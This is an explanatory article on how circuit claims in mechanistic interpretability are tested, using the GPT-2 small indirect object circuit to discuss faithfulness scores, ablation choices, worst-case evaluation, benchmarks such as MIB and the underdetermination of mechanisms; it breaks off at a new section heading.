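# Validating a circuit claim with behavioural, causal and structural evidence

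## What a circuit claim says

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the internal parts of a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes), and nobody writes down the method those weights carry out. Researchers who look for this method often report a *circuit claim*, the claim that a small part of the network carries out a particular behaviour, usually with an account of how. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating such claims, gives their general form as "component C implements computation T in model M".

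The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They claimed that 26 parts of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, let it work out who receives something in a sentence. Researchers still use their list of parts as a reference, for instance in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026).

### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design that also underlies ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and predicts what comes next. Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. The vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 *attention heads* that work in parallel, followed by one *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network).

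Heads and MLP layers don't replace the vectors as they go. Each one reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total at each token position is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and a component can pick up whatever any earlier component has written there. By the end, the vector at a given position is just a sum,

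$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{12}\text{head}_{\ell,h} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}\Big),$$

where $x_0$ is the vector that the position started with. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read.) The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix, and this gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

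Each component's contribution is a separate term in the sum, so a researcher can isolate a component by deleting or replacing its term and then running everything downstream as usual.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. Only attention heads move information from one position to another, so any task that depends on an earlier word in the sentence needs them. Elhage and colleagues showed that where a head reads from is separable from what it does with the information it reads.

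The *QK matrix* (for "query" and "key") governs where the head reads. Working at position $i$, the head computes a score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and converts the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. These weights are its *attention pattern*; when $A_{ij}$ is large, the head "attends" from position $i$ to position $j$. The *OV matrix* (for "output" and "value") governs what the head writes. The head adds

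$$\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$.

Suppose a head's OV matrix turns the vector for "Mary" into a vector that raises the logit of "Mary", and does the same for other names. That head copies names. Which name it copies depends on where it attends, which in turn depends on $x_i$. Earlier heads can write to $x_i$ and so change where this head attends. The circuit in GPT-2 small relies on this.

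### The indirect object task

An English speaker expects the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to continue with "Mary", and GPT-2 small usually gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. They generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random, with the two names in either order at the start.

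They measured the behaviour mainly by the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Yet the average probability of the right name was only 49%. The logit difference compares only the two names, so a claim based on it covers how the model chooses between them, but not why it predicts a name at that point at all.

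The proposed algorithm is short:

1. Find the names that have appeared so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop the one that appears twice (John).
3. Output the one that remains (Mary).

According to Wang and colleagues, three groups of heads carry out most of this computation. *Duplicate Token Heads* act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. *S-Inhibition Heads* (S for subject) act at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John", read that signal and write output that makes later heads attend less to both occurrences of "John". *Name Mover Heads* also act at the last token. They attend to the earlier names and copy the one they attend to, which by now is mostly "Mary". The groups don't quite match the steps, since noticing a repetition is already half of step 2. Four more groups, some with similar roles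 and one that pushes against the right answer, bring the total to 26 heads. The researchers found them by working backwards from the logits.

### Circuit, complement, ablation, patching

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a stated behaviour. A *component* is a unit of the network at whatever level of detail the researcher has chosen, and the *complement* is everything in the network outside the circuit. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that circuits originally connected *features*, meaning properties of the input that the network encodes in its activations, and that later work extended the term to connections between whole components such as attention heads.

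To find out what a circuit computes, researchers run the whole network and *ablate* the circuit's complement, which is everything outside it. They can't run the circuit alone because its components read from a residual stream that the rest of the network also writes to. Ablating a component means replacing its activation (the values it outputs on a given input) with something that no longer carries the information of interest. The replacement can be zero, an average, or a value from another input, and the choice affects the result. Researchers then treat the network's output as the circuit's output. They can also ablate a component *inside* the circuit to see what the model loses.

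*Activation patching* is more selective. A researcher runs the model on one input and saves an activation, then runs it on another input, overwrites the same activation with the saved one, and measures how the output changes. In the indirect object task, the saved activation could come from a version of the sentence above in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John". Suppose that copying one head's output from that run into the run on the original sentence shrinks the logit difference. The two sentences share their grammar and the trip to the store and differ only in the giver's name, so the head must carry information that depends on who gives the drink.

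The choice of partner prompt therefore determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version finds the parts that track language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds those that handle the landmark. A component that matters equally in both runs won't show up.

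### Three statements in one claim

With these terms in place, the claim about GPT-2 small comes apart into three statements:

- Sufficiency: these heads are enough to produce the preference for the right name.
- Dependence: the model relies on these heads for that preference.
- Role: each head performs the step that the algorithm assigns to it.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

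A model may not depend on a circuit even if the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and accurately described. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. Deleting one would not reduce the model's performance, because the other would still be there.

A circuit is not sufficient if it leaves out a component that the behaviour requires. If the published list had omitted every head that detects repetition, the Name Mover Heads would still copy names and the model would still depend on them. But the listed heads alone would lack the information about which name to avoid.

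Role is the easiest to overlook. In every sentence from the 15 templates, the name that appears twice is also the subject of the last clause, so "drop the repeated name" and "drop the subject of the last clause" always give the same answer. If a network followed the second rule, a researcher could find heads that are enough for the behaviour and that the network depends on, but the three-step story about repeated names would still be wrong.

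A checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists evidence of sufficiency and evidence of necessity separately, so a circuit can pass one and fail the other. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

### Which evidence bears on which statement

*Behavioural evidence* bears on whether a circuit is sufficient. It comes from ablating the rest of the model and comparing the circuit's outputs with those of the whole model. The main measure is *faithfulness*, or how closely the two match. If 26 heads yield nearly the same logit difference as all 144, those heads are enough, at least for these sentences and this way of ablating the others. The comparison does not show how the heads produce that result.

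Claims of dependence call for *causal evidence*, which comes from intervening on particular components and checking whether the behaviour changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that when ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour, this supports a claim about the ablation's effect on the prompts tested, but does not yet show that the behaviour resides only in that circuit. A *lack* of change is also hard to interpret, because other components sometimes take over when one is ablated, which is called self-repair.

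*Structural evidence* concerns what components compute and how they connect. Researchers get it from weights, attention patterns and activations, and use it to assess claims about a component's role. If a head is a Name Mover, it should attend to "Mary" from the last token, and its OV matrix should turn a name's vector into a higher logit for that name. Researchers can check both directly, but neither shows that the model uses the head in this task. Wang and colleagues therefore tested separately whether a head affects the output and then what it does. A strong case for a head's role also needs interventions whose results the proposed algorithm predicts.

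These labels vary between papers. Computing a faithfulness score requires ablating most of the network's heads, which is an intervention, so Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as "causally sufficient". It still makes sense to class the score as behavioural evidence, because it compares only final outputs. Mechanistic Validity's *Evidence Families* classes it the same way. The meaning of "faithful" also varies. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient, which is a much stronger requirement than matching outputs.

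"Structural" evidence has a narrow sense and a wide one. Mechanistic Validity uses the narrow sense, which covers only analysis of the weights, without running any input through the network, and puts evidence from activations in a separate category. The narrow sense is useful because self-repair happens while the network runs, so it cannot distort a reading of the weights. However, the weights may contain machinery that the network never uses on real text. From here on, "structural" has the wide sense, which includes evidence from activations. This is more practical for attention heads because where a head attends depends on the input, so its role is hard to establish from weights alone.

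The labels matter less than checking which statement each number supports. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) uses the term "validation metric substitution" for the mistake of reporting faithfulness or a similar score in support of a causal claim without stating the assumptions that the claim needs.

### Scope

All three statements are about a particular model, on particular inputs, at a particular level of detail.

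In a circuit claim, "the model" means one set of trained weights. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. The smallest set of heads they found that carried the answer to a certain task was a single head in one network and five heads in another, although the two networks got 99% and 97% of the answers right. So a circuit found in the released GPT-2 small might not exist in a second copy trained by the same recipe, even if the two behave similarly.

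The *task distribution* is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, on which the researcher tests the claim. Here the inputs are sentences from 15 templates, each with two names, one of them repeated. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results are not evidence of how the model behaves on other prompts. The claim "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects this way" is therefore broader than the experiments can support. Other circuit claims are narrower and cover only the model's response to a single prompt.

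A circuit claim can be correct and still mislead because of its level of detail. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as 1.1% of the total, which is correct if each head is counted separately at each token position. Counted simply as heads, the circuit is 26 out of 144, or 18%. More importantly, they never intervened on the MLP layers in these experiments. They ablated only other heads, and the circuit's own heads at other positions, while every MLP layer kept running. In a side experiment, removing all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. "These heads are enough" therefore means that they are enough when the MLP layers are running, and the study did not examine what those layers contribute.

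The scope of a circuit claim should also include the extraction method. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from several versions of a transformer trained to predict steps in proofs. Two versions seemed to share most of their important heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but the overlap dropped sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. They conclude that preserving the behaviour does not single out one circuit, so researchers have to specify which circuit they are reporting and how they obtained it.

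The full claim about GPT-2 small is much more modest than the usual summary. It covers only the released weights, on sentences from these templates, with every MLP layer left running. The claim is that, under these conditions, 26 attention heads acting at stated positions are enough to produce most of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, that the model depends on these heads for that preference, and that each group of heads performs its stated step.

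## Testing whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour

A faithfulness test has four steps. The researcher chooses the test inputs, chooses the source of the replacement activations, ablates everything outside the circuit, and scores the output. The same circuit can pass or fail depending on the researcher's choices at each step.

### Running the test

The inputs come from the task distribution, which for the indirect object circuit means sentences from 15 templates. Researchers should test on sentences they didn't use to find the circuit, since a circuit can fit chance patterns in one sample. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, includes a private test set for this task, with names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data.

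The replacement activations come from a second set of inputs, the *reference distribution*. Wang and colleagues used the same 15 templates with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name appears twice, so there is no right answer. They averaged each head's activation over such sentences. The average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as their grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but loses information about which name occurs twice. The choice of reference distribution therefore determines which information the circuit must compute and which the replacement activations already supply.

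Next comes the ablation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, spell it out for circuits made of *edges*, the connections from one component to a later one. They run the model on the original sentence and set the input of each component $v$ to

$$\sum_{u}\big[\,i_{uv}\,z_u + (1-i_{uv})\,z'_u\,\big],$$

where $u$ ranges over the earlier components that feed into $v$, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The vector $z'_u$ is what $u$ writes when the model runs on a corrupted sentence, for example one with "Sally" in place of the second "John". The vector $z_u$ is what $u$ writes in the *current* run, where its own input may already be partly corrupted. If every $i_{uv}$ is 1, this is the ordinary model on the original sentence. If every $i_{uv}$ is 0, it is the ordinary model on the corrupted one.

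### Scoring the output

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by the *logit difference recovered*. Let $\Delta_M(x)$ be the whole model's logit difference on prompt $x$, and $\Delta_C(x)$ the logit difference with the complement ablated. The score is

$$100\% \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_M(x)]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test prompts. The whole model averaged 3.56 and the circuit about 3.1, which gives 87%.

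This percentage is not a share of anything. It falls below 0% if the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one. It exceeds 100% if the ablated components were, on balance, suppressing the right answer, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out for a similar score. A score of 120% is therefore a mismatch, just as 80% is.

Zero on this scale may not mean "no information" either. Suppose the corrupted sentences have the opposite right answer, so that ablating everything moves the logit difference from 4 to −4. A circuit with a logit difference of 2 recovers 50% by the formula above, although it has come three quarters of the way back. Many researchers therefore use a normalised score,

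$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. In the example, $f = (2+4)/(4+4) = 0.75$. Published scores of the two kinds are not comparable unless $m(\varnothing)$ is close to zero.

Both versions depend only on the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so a circuit that gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5% and "John" 0.014% does as well as a model that gives them 50% and 1.4%. The usual remedy is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities of every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

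$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x)\big)=\sum_t p_M(t\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_M(t\mid x)}{p_C(t\mid x)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It can be too strict a measure. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, object that it penalises a circuit for one task for differing from the model in everything else, which the circuit should be free to do. A circuit that picks between the names exactly as the model does will score badly if it has lost the probability the model gives to other possible next words, such as "the" or "his". KL divergence also has no natural scale, so a value of 0.8 is hard to interpret without the value for a fully ablated model for comparison.

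Yu and colleagues also object to averaged logit differences, because a few extreme prompts can dominate the average. They prefer accuracy, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer. But accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so a circuit that gives "Mary" a slightly higher logit than the wrong name scores the same as a model that gives it a much higher one. It seems best to report both a logit difference and a KL divergence, since they fail in different ways.

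### What averaging hides

Suppose the whole model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2.

| | Model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Ratio of the averages | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Average of the ratios | | | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues' formula averages over the prompts before taking the ratio, and it gives a score of 100%. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. The circuit is off by one logit on both prompts, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancel in Wang and colleagues' formula.

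The average of ratios is no better, because prompts on which the model has almost no preference have a denominator near zero and can dominate the average. Barez and colleagues warn of this for a related score. KL divergence is never negative, so values from different prompts cannot cancel. If the two names were the only tokens in the vocabulary, the divergences here would be 0.012 and 0.083 (in natural logarithms). The second prompt is the worse match because moving from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities more than moving from 4 to 3. The simplest safeguard is to show the spread over prompts next to the average.

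### Six choices and one circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation test. No two of the seven earlier studies they examined made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Main options | Original test of the indirect object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLP layers, neurons, learned features | heads |
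| Component type | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | nodes |
| Ablation value | zero, noise, an average, a value from another input | average |
| Token positions | all, or only those outside the circuit's stated positions | stated positions |
| Direction | destroy the signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | destroy |
| Set | the circuit or its complement | complement |

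Granularity determines which units a researcher can remove, and how much each removal affects depends on the component type. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what one later component receives. Ablating whole paths is even more specific, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.

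What counts as success depends on the direction of the intervention and the set of components it targets. In a clean run, ablating the circuit should make performance collapse, while ablating its complement should leave performance intact. Researchers can also start from a corrupted run and copy clean activations into the circuit, which should restore the behaviour. This test is weaker than ablating the complement because clean activations copied into the circuit's nodes can reach the output along connections outside the circuit. When researchers corrupt every edge outside the circuit, information from the clean input can travel only along the circuit's own edges.

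Miller and colleagues then re-tested the indirect object circuit, which had scored 87% under the original settings. When they ablated edges instead of nodes and kept the stated token positions, the median score rose well above 100%. This is awkward because the published claim specifies both connections and positions, so the edge test fits it best. In other cases, testing nodes can inflate a score because it leaves connections running that the claim does not include. Scores fell when they took replacement values from single sentences instead of averages, although the drop was not statistically significant for edges. Scores also fell when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations of settings scored below 0%.

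The score depended even on details that few papers would mention. It rose steadily as more reference sentences were averaged, and it was higher for sentences where the subject's name comes first than for those where the recipient's does.

Results also varied widely between prompts. With the ablation method fixed, the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the denominators were tiny. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit less, or chosen different edges, if they had picked other reasonable settings.

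In more recent work, scores still depend on the ablation method. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports normalised scores for the same 26 heads of 0.956 when ablating with averages, 0.906 with learned constants and 0.644 with values from other sentences. A researcher who requires 0.85 would accept the circuit under the first two methods and reject it under the third. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, notes that switching the ablation method can also reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits, and that research code usually has one ablation method built in.

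### Two correct circuits for one model

Miller and colleagues tested whether one of the ablation methods is right and the others are noisy versions of it. They used models whose workings they knew in advance, built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. The "true" circuit can therefore be read from the program.

One such model outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An attention head in its second layer reads directly from the input, but it uses that connection only for the tokens' positions, and these do not depend on what the characters are. Does the edge from the input to the head belong to the circuit?

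Suppose an edge carries only positional information. If researchers replace its activation with the value from another input that has the same positions, nothing changes, so the edge looks unnecessary. If they replace it with zeros, the positional information disappears and the model fails, so the edge looks essential. Both results are correct, because the first test shows which parts carry information that varies between inputs, while the second shows which parts the computation needs at all.

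An earlier study had reached a misleading result by treating the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one and judging three automatic search methods against it, although all three searched by replacing activations with values from other inputs. The methods seemed to fall short, but when Miller and colleagues had all three search over edges and compared the results with the circuit for that kind of ablation, each method recovered it perfectly.

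In GPT-2 small, the equivalent question is whether the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to use zero ablation if they want to include this mechanism, and mean ablation if they take it as given.

Yu and colleagues want zero ablation used in every case. They argue that averages and borrowed values leave traces of the original information, and they report that published circuits fall to nearly random accuracy when everything else is set to zero. The usual objection is that zeros can be far from any value a component normally produces, so a model may break even if the deleted parts did nothing for the task. A failure under zero ablation is therefore hard to interpret, because the circuit may lack something important or the remaining heads may be receiving inputs unlike any in training. Passing is more informative, and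 Yu and colleagues found circuits that pass when they searched using the same ablation. But those circuits have to supply the constant background as well as perform the task, so finding them answers the broader question.

### Looking for the worst case

Averages can hide inputs on which a circuit does badly, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which it does worst. They tested three published circuits: the one for indirect objects, one that completes the documentation of Python functions ("docstring"), and one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year ("greater-than"). For each circuit, they paired every one of 1,000 test inputs with every one of 1,000 corrupted inputs and computed the KL divergence for all million pairs.

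| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The mean for the indirect object circuit is already poor. In natural logarithms, a divergence of 5.15 means that the tokens the model favours are about 170 times less probable under the circuit, as a geometric average. This is easier to reconcile with the 87% given how much the tests differ. This test covers the whole vocabulary, ablates edges, and uses single corrupted sentences, which could also mention a different place and object. In the earlier dataset, each corrupted sentence differed from its partner only in the names. Some of the divergence may come from losing information about the setting, which has little to do with choosing between two people.

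Many of the worst cases for the indirect object circuit involved a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are inactive on most sentences but become active when the object is romantic. They didn't test this directly, but an average score would not have suggested it at all. Their dataset had only eight possible objects, so the circuit could well do badly on others too.

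The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the model's. Those cases were the worst simply because they pair a late start year such as 94, which allows few answers, with a corrupted year of 01, which allows nearly all of them.

How many prompts does such a test need? No finite sample can bound the true maximum, but it can bound a high percentile. Sort the $n$ scores and take the one at rank $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil$, slightly above the percentile $p$ of interest. The probability that it is at least as large as the true percentile is

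$$F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil-1;\;n,\,p\big),$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. To bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and $\epsilon = 0.005$, a researcher needs 1,049 independent prompts. For the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and $\epsilon = 0.0005$, the number is 31,236. Template sentences cost almost nothing to generate, so there is little excuse for leaving this out.

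Prompts that the model gets wrong can also be scored separately. GPT-2 small errs on fewer than one in a hundred of these sentences, so its errors barely affect an average score. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* measured how often a circuit picks the same name as the model, right or wrong. With averages as replacement values, the 26 heads reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Three automatically found circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7%, while all four circuits matched at least 97.3% of the correct choices. Some of this gap arises because the errors tend to have small margins, and a slight disturbance can flip a close decision. But a gap remained when the errors were compared with correct answers that had equally small margins. Adding heads at 63 more positions raised the share of reproduced errors to about 75% and lowered the match on correct answers by less than half a percentage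 point.

### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Researchers now find most circuits automatically, and they need faithfulness scores to compare the methods. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching them one at a time is slow. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output score changes with that activation. EAP misses important edges when the gradient is near zero at the original input but large a little further away. Hanna and colleagues fixed this with EAP-IG (IG for "integrated gradients"), which averages the gradient over several points, usually five, between the corrupted input and the original.

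Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, though circuits found by exact patching were sometimes more faithful than either method's. But both methods did well on the measure that earlier studies had relied on, which was how many components a circuit shares with a known one. Hanna and colleagues conclude that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. A circuit can include nearly all the right heads and still lack a connection that the behaviour needs.

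The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has become the common standard for such comparisons. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It fixes the corrupted partner of every prompt, which removes one source of disagreement. Mueller and colleagues noticed that people used "faithfulness" for two different aims, finding the parts that help with a task and finding all the parts that affect it, for better or worse. They gave each aim its own score:

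$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit a method selects when allowed to keep a proportion $k$ of the network's edges, and $f$ is the normalised score from earlier. A higher CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is better, and CPR keeps rising if circuits overshoot the model. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is best at 0 and counts overshoot as error, so it is the better metric for judging whether a circuit behaves *like the model*.

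The benchmark measures $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joins the points with straight lines. A method whose circuits reproduced none of the behaviour until they included the whole network would get a CMD of 0.75, and random rankings score between 0.68 and 0.75. EAP-IG scored 0.03 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama 3.1.

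A CMD of 0.03 is close to perfect, but it is weak evidence about very small circuits, which are the ones people hope to understand. Half of the integral covers circuits with more than half of the edges. A method that recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards would score about 0.035.

Later entries improved on these baselines, but unevenly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on the benchmark's private test data. One team filtered out edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training data. This lowered CMD to 0.02 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, but gave 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where plain EAP had 0.09. Another team combined several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. The CPR means that, averaged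 over sizes, its circuits had more than twice the full model's preference for the right name. CPR can't exceed 1 + CMD for a single series of circuits, so the two scores must come from different selections of edges. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that a method called RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second-best on the other two.

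The gap between the two scores has since become extreme. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced a method that learns a ranking of components. Its CPR scores range from about 4 to 8 on an extended version of the benchmark, where random rankings score about 0.26. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) compared Matryoshka attribution's published circuits with those of its own method, JuntaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka attribution scored higher on CPR, mostly through overshoot. Summed over the 12 combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution. Matryoshka attribution's average CMD was therefore about 0.92, worse than the 0.75 of a method that finds nothing.

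Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose a score that gives small circuits more weight, by averaging over sizes on a logarithmic scale and capping $f$ at 1. Matryoshka attribution did better again on this score, because its circuits recover the behaviour at smaller sizes. Neither method is better overall, since Matryoshka attribution finds small circuits that are strong at the task, while the other method finds circuits that stay closer to what the model does.

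### How much a good score establishes

Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. Other papers have adopted 85% as a pass mark, including *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and flattery in language models and reports scores above 100% as overshoot. The threshold is a convention and isn't derived mathematically.

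Typical circuits may not reach it. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that a circuit "typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance". They give no source for the figure, and it is hard to compare with the results above because it is stated as variance. In the two-prompt example, the circuit that recovered 100% of the average logit difference explains only 56% of the variance between prompts. The survey's range is best read as a rough impression that published circuits leave a fair amount of behaviour unexplained.

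Still, a good score rules out some incorrect circuits, such as a list of heads that omits every detector of repeated names. If a circuit does well on fresh prompts, and far better than random circuits of the same size, then the information that distinguishes one prompt from another can pass through it from input to answer. This makes the circuit worth studying in place of the whole network.

The score measures how sufficient the circuit is. In GPT-2 small, the 26 heads keep 87% of the model's average logit difference when all other attention-head activations are replaced with their averages over three-name sentences.

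## Why matching the behaviour does not identify the mechanism

A circuit could pick the same name as GPT-2 small on every test sentence and still use a different mechanism. For instance, networks trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number can learn either of two quite different algorithms that give the same sums.

Many different circuits must give the same pattern of right and wrong answers, because there are far more possible circuits than patterns. A test on 1,000 sentences, with each answer marked right or wrong, has $2^{1000}$ possible results, or about $10^{301}$. There are about $10^{1937}$ ways to pick 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, so at least one pattern of results must belong to more than $10^{1600}$ different circuits. This doesn't prove that many circuits share a *perfect* result, since nearly all of them would do the task badly. Whether several circuits share the best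 result depends on what real networks are like.

Philosophers call the general problem *underdetermination*. Joshi and colleagues describe it as several incompatible explanations fitting all the available evidence equally well, so that choosing between them requires further assumptions. Statisticians have a related notion, *identifiability*, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies to neural networks. The definition requires specifying the questions an explanation must answer, the candidate explanations, and a measure of error. The mechanism is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest average error.

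Several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well for two reasons. In *underspecification*, there is too little data to tell them apart. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the output. Allowing only simple explanations helps with underspecification but can make overdetermination worse, because it may exclude the true explanation.

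### Two pathways to one output

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the smallest example of overdetermination. A network has one input $X$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$. The output $Y = A \lor B$ is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals $X$.

The four possible circuits contain neither node, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both. We test each one by setting every node outside it to 0 and comparing its output with the network's. To predict the effect of forcing a node to a value, we force the same node in the circuit. If the circuit doesn't contain that node, its output doesn't change. The table gives the share of inputs on which each circuit disagrees with the network.

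| Circuit | Nothing forced | $B$ forced to 1 | $A$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | $1-p$ | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 0 | $1-p$ |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "nothing forced" column gives the results of an ordinary faithfulness test, and {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass it perfectly. A researcher who prefers small circuits would discard {A, B}, the only one that describes the whole network, and would still have to choose between {A} and {B}. No principled preference can settle that choice. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the nodes alike must rank the two circuits equally.

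Forcing $B$ to 1 distinguishes the tied circuits. When $X$ is 0, the network now outputs 1, because $B$ alone is enough. The circuit {A} omits $B$, so it implies an output of 0. If $X$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, {A} is wrong half the time. Forcing $A$ to 1 makes {B} wrong in the same way, and only {A, B} matches the network in both tests.

{A} is sufficient, and a paper that claimed only that would be correct. Presenting {A} as *the* circuit is a mistake, because the evidence supports only the claim that either pathway is enough. The appendix recommends reporting all the tied explanations in such a case.

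Asking more questions about a network can rule out explanations but cannot add any, so asking fewer cannot make a mechanism identifiable. But the example is easy because its author knows which intervention to make. In a large network, a second pathway might be active on only some inputs, and nobody has a general method for finding the intervention that would reveal it.

Even a well-chosen intervention may narrow the set of candidate circuits without identifying a single one. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about a toy network, describes several circuits that scored perfectly when the experimenter swapped their activations between a clean and a corrupted run. Swapping the activations of the *rest* of the network instead gave the circuits different scores, and one set of nodes scored best. But several versions of that circuit, with the same nodes and different edges, still had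 identical scores.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

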